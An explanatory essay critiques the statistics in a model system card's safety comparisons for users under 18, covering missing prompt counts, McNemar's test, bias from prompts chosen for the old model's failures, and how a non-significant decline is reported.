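Developers publish many model comparisons in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. A table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on six categories of safety for users under 18: sexual content, emotional reliance, eating disorders, self-harm, gore, and age-restricted goods and dangerous activities. OpenAI reports that Astra did better in all six.

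The discussion of this table does not give the number of prompts per category or mention a joint test. Without the number of prompts, a reader cannot judge the individual gains. Suppose one model passes 85% of prompts, a second passes 90%, and they disagree on 15%. With 100 prompts, the second model passes 10 of the 15 they disagree on, and McNemar's exact test gives a p-value of 0.30. With 1,000 prompts, it passes 100 of 150, and the p-value is below 0.001.

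The direction of the six results gives some information. If the models were equally safe, the categories were independent and there were no ties, Astra would lead in all six with probability $1/64$, or 1.6%. This calculation assumes that the two models are interchangeable under the null hypothesis, which the choice of prompts may violate. OpenAI says that it used some of the most challenging examples from production, and that it built the prompts for its general safety benchmarks around cases its existing models did not yet handle well.

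Prompts chosen because an old model failed them can show whether a new model fixes known faults, but they can favour the new model in a comparison. Suppose two models each fail on 10% of all prompts, always the same ones for a given model, and the two models' failures are independent. On a set containing only the old model's failures, the old model scores 0% and the new one 90%, although they are equally safe overall. Adding more prompts of the same kind would lower the p-value without removing the bias. A fairer test would add prompts chosen without reference to either model's past failures.

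Statistical reporting varies within the card. One table gives 95% confidence intervals for resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. In the image input evaluation, Astra scored lower than Sol on hate, and OpenAI calls the drop "not statistically significant" without naming the test. As with speculative decoding, a non-significant result does not rule out a real decline. A confidence interval for the paired difference would show how large a decline is consistent with the data.
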